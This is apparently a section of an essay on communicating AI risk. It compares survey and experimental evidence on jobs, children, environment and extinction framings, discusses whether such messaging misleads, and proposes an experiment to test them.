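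Some actions on AI risk have real deadlines, such as the last day of a public consultation or the date of a vote. A communicator who invents a deadline risks another false alarm when it passes.

### What to ask people to do

A useful request names something the person can do, gives an honest reason to think it would help, and includes a time. The following examples are suggestions that researchers would still need to test.

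| Audience | Request | Why it might help | If–then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Talk to one safety researcher about projects that need her skills | She learns whether she would be useful before giving anything up | "If it is two o'clock on Friday, then I will email her to arrange a call" |
| Employee of an AI laboratory | Ask which test results would delay the next release, and request a written answer | Managers commit themselves before they know the results | "If the release meeting appears in my calendar, then I will add this question to the agenda" |
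| Voter | Phone a representative about one named bill before the vote | Calls have changed votes on other bills | "If I have finished breakfast on Monday, then I will call the office" |
| Official | Request money for two people who can test AI systems | The agency no longer has to rely on what companies report | "If the budget form arrives, then I will fill in that line first" |

Some experimental evidence suggests that calls from voters can influence legislators. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. A bill to regulate AI would face much better-funded opposition, so the effect could easily be smaller. A campaign can truthfully tell voters that calls like theirs have changed legislators' votes before, but it can't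 truthfully say that their call will prevent a catastrophe.

All four requests seem tiny compared with the danger. "AI may kill everyone, so phone your representative" could sound absurd, and in Witte's terms the threat would still outweigh efficacy. It might help to explain the goal of the joint effort, such as passing a bill that lets inspectors into laboratories, and to say how many votes the bill still needs and which representatives are undecided. People can then judge whether the plan could work and whether their own call would make any difference.

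Some audiences may have nothing useful to do about the risk yet. They are still entitled to accurate information, but a communicator has little reason to make it as frightening as possible.

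## Which messages about AI risk have been tested, and what did they change?

Since 2024, researchers have tested messages about AI risk on more than 15,000 people, mostly by asking their opinions. In the two tests that compared topics, extinction came last, behind jobs, children and the environment. There is much less evidence about whether any message leads people to act, or to support the policies the people promoting it want.

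### Jobs, children and the environment

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they could not rate every message highly. Each participant saw each message about three times.

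Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The wording of a single message could change a theme's score. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. People chose the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as worst.

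A ranking of the 18 messages can't show whether any of them works, because one would come first even if none made people more willing to act. Nobody in the survey had to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since they work for organisations that want to mobilise the public and were arguing against extinction messages. People who favour extinction messages might have written better ones.

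A randomised British trial from March 2026 came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the Lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though people who are already politically active may get angry more easily.

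The share who signed combines all participants, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign. The groups may also have been too small to reveal a difference. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned eight groups per country. If the British trial kept to that, each group had about 430 people, and a difference in signatures of less than about 6 percentage points between groups could easily be chance. According to the proposal, messages that work in a controlled setting also may not mobilise anyone outside it.

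Messages about jobs did much better in the American survey than in the British trial. The environment, which came first in Britain, wasn't among the American themes. The two studies used different methods in different countries, so their rankings may not apply elsewhere.

The founder's essay argues that people's behaviour matches the British ranking. About 300 people attended the largest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is easier than travelling to a protest. The town's residents also knew who would make the decision and what they stood to lose. They may have signed because the issue was local and they had a chance of winning, so a national campaign about AI's water use might do no better than PauseAI.

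Messages about children can also raise people's concern without changing what they do. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change, an AI-generated letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a similar letter written as if by their own future child. Both letters made parents feel more concern for future generations than the report did, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

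### An evening at Harvard

The best evidence that a blunt message can change minds is a survey of the audience at a single evening event, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The Harvard event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

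Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about 6 percentage points. The median rose so much because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Between the two surveys, 61% of people stayed in the same range, 33% moved to a higher one and 7% moved to a lower one.

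People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The talk may have persuaded people who hadn't yet heard the objections, or the experts may have already taken the arguments into account. With ten experts, it could also be chance.

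The event had no control group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped to hear. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates falls from 33% to 22%. No one checked whether the higher estimates lasted or led to any action. Gates's interviews with AI researchers included a follow-up months later, and far more people reported a lasting change in their beliefs than a new action at work.

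This audience also wasn't typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The event shows that an hour of argument can move some interested people who chose to attend, but not whether a post in a social media feed would have the same effect.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

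Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. The criticism resembles a psychological hypothesis called the finite pool of worry, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. Elke Weber used it in 2006 to help explain why concern about climate change tends to fade when a more urgent problem arises.

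*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test the criticism that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

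The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

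Studies from the COVID-19 pandemic are also evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who worried more about the virus tended to worry more about the climate too, although attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose.

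That difference between worry and attention limits what we can conclude from the headline experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That is reasonable for what readers worry about minutes after seeing five headlines, but it doesn't follow for institutions, which have limited time and money. If a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year and spends three on extinction, it has seven left for everything else, even if its members are equally worried about both. Warnings could also lead to more hearings in total, and asking individuals to rate their concern can't show which of these happens.

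### An essay that spread on its own

Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* was probably the most widely seen warning about AI in 2026, but it was never part of an experiment. Shumer, who runs an AI company, published it in February, and it reportedly got tens of millions of views. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and most carried on as normal. He said AI had taken over much of his technical work and warned that the same would happen in other professions. He mainly advised readers to start using the best AI tools seriously, and also to save money.

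We don't know what the essay changed. Social media platforms usually count a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if they don't read it. To measure the essay's effect, someone would have had to show it to a random half of a group and compare the two halves a few weeks later.

Shumer's message does have features that other experiments suggest are useful. He gave readers something they could start that evening and that would clearly benefit them. The comparison with 2020 probably helped people imagine how a trend that looks small could soon change their lives. But the comparison also assumes its conclusion, because readers remember February 2020 for the pandemic that followed and have forgotten the months in which some people were worried and nothing happened.

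The advice also protects the reader's career without making AI any safer, and if many people followed it, AI companies would gain customers. It may still help indirectly, because people who try a new system often become more worried about AI, as Carlsmith observed. Anyone who treats the essay as a model for communicating risk should first find out whether its readers took any action beyond subscribing to a chatbot.

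### Should a warning start with jobs or with extinction?

People who want stronger rules for AI disagree about what to say first. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should begin with harms people already feel, and then connect them to broader rules. For example, they argue that anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental movement.

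In the essay, the founder cites a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful content Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the content she saw, and Parliament has kept extending it despite strong opposition. The founder concedes, though, that the overlap between such laws and the rules needed for the most capable AI is the least proven part of the argument.

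The strategy's weakest point is that campaigns could stall at shallow measures. A legislator who wants to protect children from chatbots can ban them for under-18s, but that would do nothing about a dangerous system that a company uses only internally. Voters worried about jobs might be satisfied with money for retraining. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that success depends on campaigners deliberately pushing beyond such measures.

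Others think people should say plainly what they fear most. Soares argued in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that listeners take the danger more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem embarrassed by it. People who want a treaty that stops companies from building superintelligence probably can't win support for it without explaining why superintelligence is dangerous. Plain speaking also seems to work on some politicians. The campaign group ControlAI, with a staff of three, talked about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. But nobody knows how many would have agreed if it had talked about children instead.

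Both sides could be right, each about a different audience. A parliamentarian may have half an hour with an expert and the power to act on what she hears, while a voter gives a message a few seconds and can do little on their own about superintelligence.

Supporters of concrete messages also say that years of warnings about extinction have failed, but the evidence for this is weak. The founder's essay cites Seismic Foundation figures in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach, who works for that foundation, and his colleagues write that such concern has held steady at around 60%. The findings probably differ because people were asked different questions. Polls also can't show what people would have thought without the warnings.

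A possible compromise is to start with present harms and work up to extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends this after focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The recommended story begins with jobs, children, data centers and privacy, continues with the attack on Hugging Face, and ends with the possibility of a catastrophe. Engagious found that it appealed to both sexes and both political camps. This suggests that a message can include extinction and still keep an audience's goodwill, but focus groups are small, and turning a dial takes much less effort than acting on a message.

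### Is it misleading to choose messages by their pull?

Choosing a message because it tested well risks misleading people. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending this. They explain that a vivid story, such as the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, may make people think such cases are more common than they are, but conclude that stories like it are useful for raising concern "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice knowingly benefits from some of the audience overestimating the danger.

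A communicator can honestly choose a subject because the audience cares about it. A doctor can truthfully tell one smoker about cancer and another about the cost of cigarettes. The message becomes deceptive when it leaves people with a belief the communicator knows is false, or hides the campaign's purpose. Suppose a group whose real fear is extinction runs advertisements about data centers' water use because the environment scored 100, though its staff think the water use is a minor problem. Supporters who found out could reasonably feel used, and might trust the group less when it did talk about extinction.

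Extinction messages can also mislead. Kestin and Soares report that estimates rose after the talk, but a higher estimate is an improvement only if the earlier one was too low. The median AI researcher gave 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question, and 10% in the next one, so someone who thought the chance was 50% was already far above both. Kestin and Soares added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the figures aren't fully comparable. Asking the audience afterwards to state the best argument against Soares would have shown whether they understood the subject better or had only become more alarmed.

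One safeguard is for campaigners to ask whether they would be willing to tell the audience why they chose a message. They would probably be willing to say "We talk about chatbots and children because you care about them, and because the same safety tests could prevent something worse," but not "We used this case because you will think it happens more often than it does."

### An experiment that could settle most of the dispute

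Researchers could test both strategies at once by randomly assigning people to four groups. The first would read about harm to jobs and children, the second would read about extinction, and the third would read a story that moves from one to the other, as Engagious suggests. The fourth would read about something unrelated to AI. Advocates of each approach should write several versions of their message, so that one poorly worded version doesn't make the whole theme look ineffective.

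Everyone could then email their representative about two real bills. One would be narrow, such as a ban on companion chatbots for children, and the other would require independent safety tests before companies release their most capable systems. If people who read about children wrote in support of both bills, that would be good evidence that concern about present harms spreads to broader rules. If they wrote only about the narrow one, campaigners who care most about extinction would have to argue about extinction directly.

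Six months later, the researchers would ask how high people rank AI among other issues and whether they had done anything else about it. They would also check how accurate people's beliefs were, such as their beliefs about how often chatbots have contributed to a suicide. Finally, they would tell people what the organisation behind each message worries about most and ask whether they still trust it.

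The experiment would have to be large, because few people email a politician. If 2% of the control group did so and a message raised this to 3%, the researchers would need about 3,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a message that gets 3% from one that gets 3.5% would take almost 20,000 per group. An experiment on AI and jobs by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) included 11,418 people in three countries and recorded a real political action, signing a Change.org petition, as one outcome. Reliably comparing four groups at the rates above would take several times as many people.

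Messages for politicians need a separate test. A group like ControlAI could request meetings with 200 legislators, open a random half of the meetings with extinction and the other half with children, and then count how many legislators in each group publicly support the same bill. This would add little cost, because the group already holds such meetings.
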